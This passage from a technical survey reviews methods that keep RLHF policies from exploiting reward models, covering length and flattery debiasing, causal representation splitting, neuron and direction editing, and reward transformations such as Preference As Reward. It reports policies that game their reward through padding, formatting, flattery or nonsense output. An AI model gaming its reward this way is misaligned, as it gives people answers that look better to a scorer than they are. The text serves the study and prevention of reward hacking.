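| Skywork, a public reward model | 63.3% | 51.3% | 29.4% | 13.2% |
| InfoRM | 62.8% | 51.9% | 25.2% | 11.0% |
| DIR | 66.2% | 56.9% | 31.3% | 19.7% |

DIR's policy also wrote shorter answers than the starting model on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, averaging 679 tokens compared with 754. A language model judging the two preferred the policy's answers 54.3% of the time. The judge's instructions described concision as a virtue, which may have favored the shorter answers.

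About three quarters of DIR's total benchmark gain came from TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, so the benchmark average overstates its improvement on most tasks. Its policy's TriviaQA score rose from 32.6% to 55.9%, while policies trained with three other reward models scored about 50%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the policies that many facts, so they probably changed how they phrased their answers. Without TriviaQA, DIR's policy gained 0.9 points on average over the starting model and led InfoRM's by 0.7.

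The evidence for DIR is stronger with the other starting model. Its average score rose from 55.7% to 59.3% with DIR, with gains on eight of the nine benchmarks, but fell slightly to 55.3% with InfoRM. DIR also beat InfoRM on both versions of AlpacaEval, although the Skywork model had the highest raw win rate. Li and colleagues give no error bars, and MT-Bench has only 80 two-turn conversations, so a five-point difference on it could be due to chance.

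They also added DIR's penalty to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With the penalty, the Llama policy's win rate over its starting model on ArenaHard rose from 44.1% to 49.1%. The penalty undid most of the harm from this training but did not make the policy better than its starting model. Training a DIR reward model took 67 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 50 for a standard model and 75 for InfoRM.

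### Flattery and formatting

For flattery, Li and colleagues used the test already described for InfoRM, in which they added "Yes, you are right." to the start of some answers in HelpSteer3. With 40% of the training pairs altered, the three reward models had these accuracies on unaltered test pairs and on pairs where the worse answer contained the sentence:

| How often the sentence went to the preferred answer | Standard, unaltered → added | InfoRM, unaltered → added | DIR, unaltered → added |
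|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86.0% → 88.9% | 88.1% → 90.3% | 87.4% → 93.9% |
| 50% | 87.0% → 84.8% | 87.7% → 88.3% | 89.8% → 89.1% |
| 70% | 84.4% → 82.6% | 86.3% → 87.2% | 87.4% → 88.6% |

At 70%, where flattery was misleading, the standard model lost accuracy when the sentence appeared, while InfoRM and DIR did not. Li and colleagues repeated the three conditions with 20% and 80% of pairs altered, for a total of nine. DIR was more accurate than InfoRM in eight of the nine conditions when the worse answer contained the sentence, but in only five on unaltered pairs.

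A reward model that ignores the sentence should do equally well on both tests. InfoRM came closest, with its two accuracies differing by an average of 1.7 points over the nine conditions, compared with 3.0 for DIR and 3.5 for the standard model. DIR's largest difference was a gain of 6.5 points in the first row of the table, which suggests that the model had learned to score answers lower for containing the sentence. Doing so raises accuracy on the test, because the sentence only appears in the worse answer. In the three conditions where the sentence usually went to the preferred answer, as one would expect of real flattery, DIR and InfoRM ignored it about equally well, with average differences of 1.5 and 1.3 points.

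The test is also easier than the real problem. DIR's predictor had exact labels for a fixed sentence, but a sycophantic response can agree with a false claim in many different ways. A developer would need a way to label such responses before DIR could penalise them.

Formatting is easier to label. Li and colleagues took about 71,600 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a machine-rated dataset, and added pairs in which a bold or list-formatted answer beat a plain version. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%, but the standard model then preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the 50% of a model with no preference. An earlier method that penalises correlation with formatting did about as well, at 50.5% and 53.0%.

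Removing the biased pairs also worked, at 49.0% and 52.5%. But the model trained on the filtered data averaged 78% over four categories of RewardBench, against 84% for the standard model and 89% for DIR. Li and colleagues conclude that filtering damages a reward model's general ability. If the filter removed only the added pairs, about 2% of the data, a loss of six points is surprisingly large, and some of it may be variation between training runs. DIR scored lower than the standard model in one category, at 93.0% against 98.3%.

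A reward model can have a separate bias predictor for each feature. Li and colleagues penalised length and flattery together in a test where 40% of pairs were altered and the flattering sentence was usually in the preferred answer. Accuracy on the flattery test was 84.4%, compared with 82.6% for the standard model and 88.6% when only flattery was penalised. The correlation with length was slightly higher than with the length penalty alone, although overall accuracy on RM-Bench was better. All the flattery and formatting results come from scoring fixed answers, because Li and colleagues trained policies only against the reward models corrected for length.

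### What it costs to suppress length

People sometimes have good reason to prefer long answers. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that people want detail for some questions and brevity for others, so suppressing the preference for length on every question makes the reward model less accurate. They tested this on WebGPT using ODIN, their own method ALBM, and a standard reward model trained on data balanced so that longer answers no longer won more often. The last column below combines their figures with the 56% of WebGPT pairs in which the longer answer wins.

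| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | How often it picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | about 73% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | about 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | about 48% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | about 59% |

ODIN's error rate rose from 19% to 45% on pairs where annotators favoured the longer answer. Its accuracy improved on the other pairs but still fell by 4.3 points overall. In Chen and colleagues' own experiment, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, possibly because their model kept much of its preference for length. It still picked the longer answer in 73% of pairs (last column), whereas on WebGPT it lost that preference entirely. However, the two experiments also used different data.

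Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if the longer answer won, whether or not the prompt called for a long answer. The longer answer may have won because it was more accurate. Any method that stops favouring long answers will lose some accuracy on these pairs almost by definition, so the fall in overall accuracy is better evidence of a real drawback than the errors on these pairs.

ODIN's less accurate reward model didn't produce a much worse policy. GPT-4o preferred the ODIN policy's answers in 28% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 31%, and the rest were ties. The ODIN policy's answers were also about a fifth shorter, averaging 206 tokens against 261. On prompts from the length-sensitive group, however, it won 26% of comparisons and lost 40%. The policy based on the balanced data won 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%. Its answers averaged only 125 tokens, shorter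 than the SFT model's 198.

DIR shows the same trade-off when its penalty is stronger. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is more elaborate, while in its easy pairs the correct answer is the elaborate one. When Li and colleagues raised the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on hard pairs and fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on easy pairs. On pairs with matching styles, where only the content differs, it fell from 73.6% to 71.3%. The model therefore depended less on style but did not get better at judging content. The stronger penalty also lowered accuracy on RewardBench, and Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for their main experiments.

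Other evidence suggests that correcting for length can improve accuracy. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* uses the scores of answers with similar lengths to estimate how much of each score is due to length, then subtracts that amount without changing the reward model. This raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. But *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) broke down RewardBench results by type of pair and found that earlier length corrections often raised accuracy where length was misleading and lowered it where length pointed to the right answer. Whether a correction helps overall therefore depends partly on how many pairs of each type the test contains.

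ALBM tries to avoid the loss by letting the prompt decide how much length should count. Like ODIN, it has a quality head and a length head, but it keeps both and adds a third that reads only the prompt $x$ and produces a weight $w(x)$. The reward for an answer $y$ is

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

On WebGPT, ALBM was slightly more accurate than the standard reward model. Its policy won 37% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 28%, with answers averaging 228 tokens. The standard reward model was more accurate with the other two language models that Bu and colleagues tried, scoring 64.5% to ALBM's 63.3% with Llama3-8B and 63.3% to 62.9% with Vicuna-13B. ALBM still beat ODIN by 3.1 and 4.2 points, so the adaptive weight recovered most of the accuracy lost by suppressing length.

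## Can irrelevant features be separated or cut out inside the reward model?

ODIN and DIR work only on features that developers have thought of and can measure in every training answer. A reward model might instead learn which parts of its internal vector to keep out of the score. Developers can also edit the parts of a finished reward model that respond to a bias, which needs little labelled data and no retraining. Most of these methods borrow from causal inference, which studies what would happen if one thing changed while everything else stayed the same.

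### Splitting the representation in two

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CausalRM, an extension of InfoRM. The language model turns the prompt and answer into an internal vector $h$. An encoder then maps $h$ to two smaller noisy vectors, a "causal" $z^c$ with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" $z^{nc}$ with 512. The layer that computes the reward takes only $z^c$ as input. The non-causal vector is meant to capture length, style and anything else that shouldn't affect the score.

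The encoder could still put length into $z^c$, so the split depends on the training losses. The encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_c D_c + \lambda_{nc} D_{nc} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}} L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on scores computed from $z^c$. $D_c$ and $D_{nc}$ are InfoRM's compression penalty applied to $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$ respectively. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is a decoder's error in rebuilding $h$ from both vectors, which discourages the encoder from discarding information. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of an extra adversarial layer that predicts the preferred answer from $z^{nc}$. That layer learns to lower $L_{\text{adv}}$, while the encoder learns to raise it by removing from $z^{nc}$ whatever predicts the preferred answer. A gradient reversal layer allows both in one training step by flipping the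 sign of the adversarial layer's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

These losses may not keep a spurious feature out of the score. If the longer answer usually wins, length would help the adversarial layer, so the encoder removes it from $z^{nc}$. The reconstruction loss still encourages the encoder to keep length somewhere, and the only place left is $z^c$, where length also helps predict the labels. Only the compression penalty on $z^c$ discourages this, and InfoRM already has that penalty. In theory, then, CausalRM should separate out features that don't predict the label, but not the ones that cause reward hacking.

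### What CausalRM's experiments found

The results are better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, then trained policies against them with PPO. They compared CausalRM with a standard reward model, InfoRM, and GoalRM, an earlier method that trains the representation to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. The table gives averages over three runs. Its familiar problems come from the two collections used in training, and its unfamiliar problems come from five others.

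| Reward model | Reward model accuracy, familiar | Reward model accuracy, unfamiliar | Policy accuracy, familiar | Policy accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

Policy accuracy here is the share of problems where the policy's final answer is correct, so the test doesn't depend on a learned gold model. As training went on, accuracy fell to varying degrees with the other three reward models but kept rising with CausalRM, along with the predicted reward.

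InfoRM collapsed even though its reward model was only slightly less accurate than the standard one. Yang and colleagues found that its policy often stopped before giving a final answer in the required box, so the grader had nothing to mark. In another test, they took correct solutions and changed only the boxed answer, from right to wrong. The reward fell in 86% of cases with CausalRM and 65% with the standard model, but in only 29% with InfoRM. This suggests that InfoRM's policy often stopped early because its reward hardly depended on the final answer.

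It is less clear how much of CausalRM's advantage comes from splitting the representation. When Yang and colleagues removed the split, reward model accuracy fell by 4.0 points on familiar problems and 3.1 on unfamiliar ones. But this version's figures match the InfoRM baseline's on every benchmark, and that baseline used a compression weight of 0.1, while CausalRM used 0.001. If the two are the same model, the comparison changes the strength of compression as well as the split. Removing only the adversarial loss is a cleaner test, and it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on familiar problems and 4.1 on unfamiliar ones.

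To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues sorted correct solutions into bands by length and measured how much the average normalised reward varied between bands. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.14 for the version without the split. This test compares answers to different prompts, as ODIN's length penalty does, so it could miss a preference between a long and a short solution to the same problem.

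They also planted a spurious feature in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the phrase was added to each answer independently, the answer containing it was the preferred one in 94% of the pairs where only one answer had it. In the test data, the phrase appeared in 30% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones. Compared with models trained on the original data, accuracy on the Anthropic test pairs fell by 11.4 points for the standard model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. The phrase predicted the training labels very well, so nothing in the objective explains why CausalRM relied on it so little.

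On Anthropic's dialogue prompts, a language model judge preferred the CausalRM policy's answers to the standard policy's in 54.8% of comparisons, preferred the standard policy's in 12.1%, and rated the rest as ties. Against InfoRM's policy, the CausalRM policy won 45.5% of comparisons and lost 16.9%. Two other judge models also favoured CausalRM.

### Hiding the type of prompt

An adversarial network can also be applied to the representation that the reward does use. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) used one to address a bias that comes from the prompt rather than the answer. In Anthropic's data, people judged answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness and answers to harmful requests by harmlessness. A reward model trained on these data never learns how someone who cares about helpfulness would judge an answer to a harmful request.

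Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended dataset in which every pair also has a machine-made label for the other objective. This let them vary how often the objective matched the type of prompt. They compared three reward models:

- The base model takes the objective as an extra input.
- The multihead model computes one representation of the answer and passes it to a separate output layer for each objective.
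- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to read the objective from the multihead model's representation, while the representation learns to prevent this.

The network predicts the objective as a stand-in for the prompt type, because real datasets wouldn't label the type. The table gives accuracy on new pairs where the objective did not match the prompt type:

| Share of training pairs with matching objective and prompt type | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
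|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial network helped most at 80% and 90%, where it added over 2.5 points to the multihead model. It did not lower accuracy on matching pairs. At 100%, as in Anthropic's original data, all three models were barely better than chance on mismatched pairs, and the adversarial model was the worst. Adversarial training can make use of a few exceptions to a pattern, but it needs some in the data. These results come from small networks on top of a frozen language model, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar scored fixed answers without training a policy.

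### Fixing the neurons that track a bias

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes CIRM, which edits a reward model each time it scores an answer. It targets five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and how many words the answer shares with the prompt. For each feature, CIRM uses 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity has the strongest positive or negative rank correlation with it. It holds those neurons at their median values, so they no longer contribute to the difference between two answers' scores. The edits affected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and 0.085% in FsfairX, a larger one.

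CIRM avoided the usual trade-off between pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter one is. But it also changed very little, as a comparison with post-hoc calibration, the length correction described earlier, makes clear:

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer better | Accuracy, shorter answer better |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| GRM with post-hoc calibration | 90.6% | 88.4% |
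| GRM with CIRM | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| FsfairX with post-hoc calibration | 93.5% | 86.0% |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% |

FsfairX had a large length bias, and CIRM left nearly all of it in place. Calibration removed about half of the gap but lost 1.7 points on the other pairs. On pairs where one of the other four features was misleading, CIRM gained at most about one point, and accuracy fell slightly where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose by less than 0.2 points for both models.

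The same study used the edited reward models to train policies by direct preference optimization. The reward models picked the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the study trained two language models on these pairs. With GRM, CIRM reduced the share of pairs in which the chosen answer had more exclamation marks from 67.6% to 61.9%, and the share in which it was longer from 54.9% to 51.7%. With FsfairX, neither share fell. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval still rose in all four combinations of reward model and policy, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The study reports no error bars for these gains, and those with FsfairX are hard to attribute to less biased choices, because the choices were about as biased as before. A simple length penalty raised the length-corrected win rate more than CIRM did in every case, though it lowered the uncorrected one.

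Single neurons often respond to several things at once, so *SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders. These networks represent a model's internal state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

### Removing a direction

Mechanistic reward shaping, from Fein and colleagues, works on the final internal vector as a whole. It starts with pairs of answers that differ mainly in the unwanted feature, such as a concise and a padded version of the same correct solution. The average vector for the concise answers is subtracted from the average for the padded ones, and the result, scaled to length one, is the bias direction $p$. Before the reward model computes a score from a vector $h$, the method removes the part of $h$ that lies along this direction:

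$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, this makes the average score of the padded answers equal to that of the concise ones on the data used to find $p$. Individual pairs can still differ. Suppose the vector has just two entries, one for correctness and one for verbosity, and the score is the first minus half the second:

| Answer | Vector | Score before | Score after |
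|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Padded, correct | (2, 3) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Concise, wrong | (1.5, 1) | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Before the correction, the concise wrong answer scores higher than the padded correct one, but afterwards it scores lower than both correct answers. The calculation would work equally well if the model rewarded verbosity instead of penalising it.

This matters because Fein and colleagues found both kinds of error in the mathematics test described earlier. To build it, they had an 8-billion-parameter language model solve each problem 100 times, took one correct and one wrong solution, and had the same model pad the correct one. The older reward model barely distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones at their original lengths, but often chose the correct solution once it was padded. Padding made several newer reward models choose the correct solution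 less often.

A policy trained against one of these newer models could gain reward by giving a short wrong answer instead of a long correct one. Training data curated against verbosity may not be the only cause of this bias toward short answers, because Yang and colleagues' baseline reward models, trained on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, also gave lower scores to longer correct solutions.

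Removing the length direction significantly reduced the bias in both the older and the newer models, without lowering accuracy on the concise solutions. Fein and colleagues also found that adding a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think") to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, the models generally preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and hedged answers where they had ranked them wrongly. The correction also worked for a bias towards answers in certain positions, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not drop significantly. It was much less effective for sycophancy and for preferences between the writing styles of different language models, which a single direction doesn't capture well. All of these tests score fixed answers, so they don't show how a policy would respond to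 the corrected reward.

### What "causal" requires

A feature of an answer has a causal effect on preference if changing that feature alone would change which answer people choose. This effect is rarely clear from preference data, because the two answers in a pair usually differ in many ways. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which such data would reveal causal effects. One is that the people judging one kind of answer don't differ in some hidden way from those judging another. This fails if, for example, medical experts both ask more technical questions and prefer more technical answers. Another is that a set of underlying features fully determines the reward, and that every combination of those features can occur in the data. But complete answers are seldom short, so the data contain little evidence about how people value completeness and brevity separately.

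They measured how much this matters using UltraFeedback answers with ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. The labels depended only on these two ratings, with instruction-following counting three times as much, but the reward model saw only the text. As the correlation between the two features in the training pairs rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar pairs fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Only pairs of this second kind show how the features trade off against each other. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of such pairs is

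$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

which is 50% at zero correlation, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. In the full UltraFeedback dataset the correlation is 0.63.

Yang and colleagues prove that a representation like $z^c$ can recover the causal features, up to a reversible change of coordinates. Their proof assumes data from several environments that differ only in the spurious features, and a representation whose distribution is the same in all of them. CausalRM's training loss doesn't use environments, so the proof doesn't show that the trained model has found the causal features. The boxed-answer test is better evidence because it changes only one feature of the solution.

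In CIRM and mechanistic reward shaping, the developer decides which features, such as length or hedging, shouldn't count, and supplies examples for locating them. Neither method is designed to discover which features are causal. CIRM locates features by correlation, so a neuron that tracks length may also carry information about detail, and length can still affect the score through other neurons. Fein and colleagues' matched pairs come closer to a controlled experiment, although padding a solution also changes its style.

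Preference data alone is therefore not enough for these methods. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting more informative data, for instance by asking people to explain their choices or by showing them answers that differ in one chosen feature. Even a perfect experiment would only reveal what causes people's choices. If annotators like length for its own sake, length does cause their choices, and the developer has to decide whether the reward should ignore it.

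## Does it help to cap the reward that any response can earn?

The methods described so far change which features of an answer affect its score. Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and transform its scores before they reach the policy. Because raw scores are unbounded, a policy that has found an exploit can keep getting more reward from it. A transformation that levels off at high scores limits how much reward the exploit can produce.

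### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed a transformation called Preference As Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the SFT model writes $M$ reference answers, and the reward model scores them. If the policy's answer scores $r$ and the reference answers score $r_{\text{ref}}^1$ to $r_{\text{ref}}^M$, the policy earns

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\left(r - r_{\text{ref}}^m\right)$$

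Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge would prefer the policy's answer to that reference answer. With a single reference, the rewards are:

| Score advantage over the reference | Reward | Slope of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

The first two points of advantage add 0.38 to the reward, and the next three add only 0.11. The slope is steepest at an advantage of zero, which is about where training begins, because the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model.

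The comparison with a reference matters because the Bradley-Terry loss determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A sigmoid applied to the raw score might therefore be nearly flat from the start on one prompt and steep on another.

### The ranking stays the same

The sigmoid always increases, so the answer with the higher raw score still earns more. If the reward model overrates padded answers, PAR overrates them too. Best-of-n sampling with one reward model picks the same answer with or without PAR. PAR also wouldn't change *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), which trains a policy to imitate best-of-n using only the ranking of rewards. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with a value between 0 and 1 that depends only on how the answer ranks among the starting model's answers, so applying a sigmoid first would make no difference.

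Ordinary reinforcement learning is different because it maximises average reward, and a transformation can change which policy has the higher average. Suppose one style of writing always scores 1.5 points above the reference, while another relies on a trick that scores 5 points above it half the time and 1 point below it otherwise. The trick has the higher average raw score, 2.0 against 1.5. Under PAR, it averages 0.63 and the reliable style 0.82, so the policy earns more reward without the trick.

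PAR also changes which improvements increase the reward most. Raising a weak answer's score from −1 to 1 adds 0.46 to its reward, about four times as much as raising a good answer's score from 2 to 5.

This doesn't help against a trick that works every time. If the trick always scores 5 and an honest answer always scores 2, the trick still earns 0.11 more under PAR. A large enough KL penalty can discourage the policy from pursuing such a small gain. In theory, fully optimising a reward with a KL penalty of weight $\eta$ multiplies the odds of the trick over the honest answer by $e^{\Delta/\eta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. At $\eta = 1$, the factor is about 20 with raw scores and 1.12 with PAR. Fu and colleagues used $\eta = 0.005$ in their main experiments, and at that setting the factor is about six billion even with PAR, so PAR can only slow the policy's move towards the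 trick. They accept that reward hacking is unavoidable if training lasts long enough, and present PAR as a way to give developers more time to stop training.

### Comparison with other methods

Fu and colleagues trained a reward model and policies from Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on about 33,000 filtered examples from UltraFeedback. The reward model agreed with about 70% of the test labels. They ran PPO for one pass through the data. At ten points during training, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the policy's answers with the SFT model's on 256 test prompts. When PPO used the raw reward, the proxy reward kept rising while the policy's win rate fell. One of these policies answered a request for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace with a nearly nonsensical string of technical words.

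They compared PAR with seven other methods and continued the three with the highest win rates on AlpacaEval for a second epoch:

| Method | What it does | First epoch | Second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Applies a sigmoid to the score advantage | Highest final win rate | Win rate stayed high |
| Minmax | Rescales scores by the lowest and highest so far | Among the top three on AlpacaEval | Win rate fell |
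| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | Among the top three on AlpacaEval | Win rate fell |
| Clip | Limits scores to one standard deviation around the running mean | Win rate fell as proxy reward rose | – |
| Meanstd | Rescales scores by the running mean and standard deviation | Win rate fell as proxy reward rose | – |
| LSC | Applies a log-sigmoid to the score advantage | Win rate fell as proxy reward rose | – |
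| Reg | Penalises large scores in reward model training | Win rate fell as proxy reward rose | – |
| ODIN | Separates length from quality | Win rate fell as proxy reward rose | – |

On AlpacaEval, PAR's win rate was at least five points above those of the other methods.

Clip and Minmax also limit the reward, so a limit alone doesn't explain PAR's advantage. But their limits depend on the scores seen during training, so when the policy finds higher-scoring answers, the limits rise and the policy can earn more than before. PAR's reference answers come from the SFT model, which doesn't change.

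A fixed limit can work without a sigmoid. When Fu and colleagues cut off raw scores above a ceiling, lowering the ceiling reduced reward hacking. So did raising the KL penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1. The reference also mattered, since a sigmoid of the raw score did much worse than PAR with one reference answer. One reference worked about as well as ten. When they used a curve that starts almost flat and rises most steeply at an advantage of 3, training was slower at first and led to reward hacking later.

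PAR's reward keeps rising somewhat past the point where the reward model becomes unreliable. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted probability of an answer beating the reference tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8, then became a poor guide. An answer reaches 0.8 with an advantage of 1.4 points over the reference. PAR's reward increases by 0.30 as the advantage grows from zero to 1.4 points, and by up to another 0.20 beyond that, so training still rewards the policy for entering the unreliable region.

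Comparing methods at the end of training also favours those whose win rate declines late. Fu and colleagues report that PAR did little to improve the peak win rate during training. A developer who tested the policy often enough to catch that peak might therefore do nearly as well without PAR. PAR's practical benefit is that it matters less when training stops.

### Stability in other models

Fu and colleagues later repeated the comparison between PAR and the raw reward on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. The PPO results were:

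| Starting model | Raw reward | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Win rate gradually fell as proxy reward rose | Win rate kept improving |
| Gemma2-9B | Reward hacking, then win rate fell to zero | Remained stable |
| Llama3.1-8B | Reward hacking, then a sharp collapse | Win rate stayed above 60% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Improved gradually | Improved gradually |

In the two collapses, the proxy reward fell along with the win rate, so the policy was no longer exploiting the reward model; training had broken down. PPO's critic, the network that estimates expected reward, is less accurate when rewards vary widely, and its errors cause erratic changes in the policy. PAR makes prediction easier because its rewards lie between 0 and 1, which limits their variance to 0.25 however large the raw scores become. Some of PAR's largest gains may therefore come from steadier training rather than from preventing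 exploits.

The results with GRPO, which has no critic, fit this explanation. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under the raw reward. It also fell under PAR, but only to about 62%. Direct preference optimization reached about 74%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO did slightly better under the raw reward than under PAR, at 84% against 81%.

GRPO also undoes part of PAR's effect by dividing each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a group has two answers with advantages of 2 and 5, their rewards become −1 and +1 whether or not PAR has compressed them. Fu and colleagues used groups of five, where the spacing between answers can still matter, but the top answer's lead no longer shrinks just because all the rewards are close to 1.

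To check the automated judge, two of the paper's authors compared 200 answers from PAR policies with reference answers. They preferred the policies' answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, and the judge, GPT-5-nano, chose them 68.5% of the time. The two authors didn't rate any answers from policies trained on the raw reward, so their ratings support the judge's overall win rate but not PAR's lead over those policies.

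### Combining several rewards

The log-sigmoid method in Fu and colleagues' comparison came from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They define a good answer as one that a judge would prefer to a reference answer. With a KL penalty, the policy should then favour each answer according to its probability of being good. The reward that achieves this is the logarithm of that probability:

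$$u = \log \sigma\left(r - r_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another would beat it 99.9% of the time. At a KL weight of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10, while training on $u$ multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart, so the smaller shift seems safer.

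Unlike PAR, the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. Improving a terrible answer from −5 to −2 raises the reward by 2.88 under the log-sigmoid but by only 0.11 under PAR. The log-sigmoid therefore gives the policy a stronger incentive to improve its worst answers, but also exposes the critic to large negative rewards.

Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid transformation with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, they set the reference reward at the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores on each prompt. The transformed reward produced higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence they compared. Policies trained on it also used two shortcuts less, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying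 the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made results worse.

It is unclear why the same transformation failed in Fu and colleagues' experiment. They used different models, different data and a weak KL penalty, any of which could matter.

When developers add several rewards together, the log-sigmoid transformation also makes it harder for an excellent score on one quality to make up for a poor score on another. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has a 99% chance on one and 45% on the other. Their raw scores both total 4.39 points above the references, so the second answer's excellent score fully makes up for its poor one. The log-sigmoid rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities. If the two judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the answer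 beats the references on both qualities, which is 81% for the first answer and 45% for the second.

Transforming rewards before summing them changes the ranking of answers, so it can affect best-of-n. Wang and colleagues drew up to 191 answers per prompt and selected the one with the highest combined reward. The selected answers beat the SFT model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness more often when the rewards were transformed than when they were not.

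### Stopping at a measured threshold

Both transformations level off at a point that depends on the SFT model's answers. Developers can instead measure where a reward stops tracking quality, as Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues did in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text metrics as a stand-in for true quality. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which quality peaked the proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of thresholds differed from the proxy points found by training on each reward alone.

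Their most successful method keeps the policy close to its starting point while holding the average of each reward at its threshold. During training, the weight on each reward rises when the average is too low and falls when it is too high. The weight can become negative, in which case the policy is penalized for earning more of that reward. PAR, by contrast, always gives a slightly higher reward for a higher score. However, the threshold applies to the average over many answers, so individual answers can still exceed it.

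The method produced better final quality than PPO with fixed weights and was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too high or too low made the results worse. Finding the thresholds took ten training runs, although Moskovitz and colleagues also gave ordinary PPO ten runs to choose its weights. Another version searched for the thresholds in a single run and also did well, but it still needed measurements of true quality during that run.

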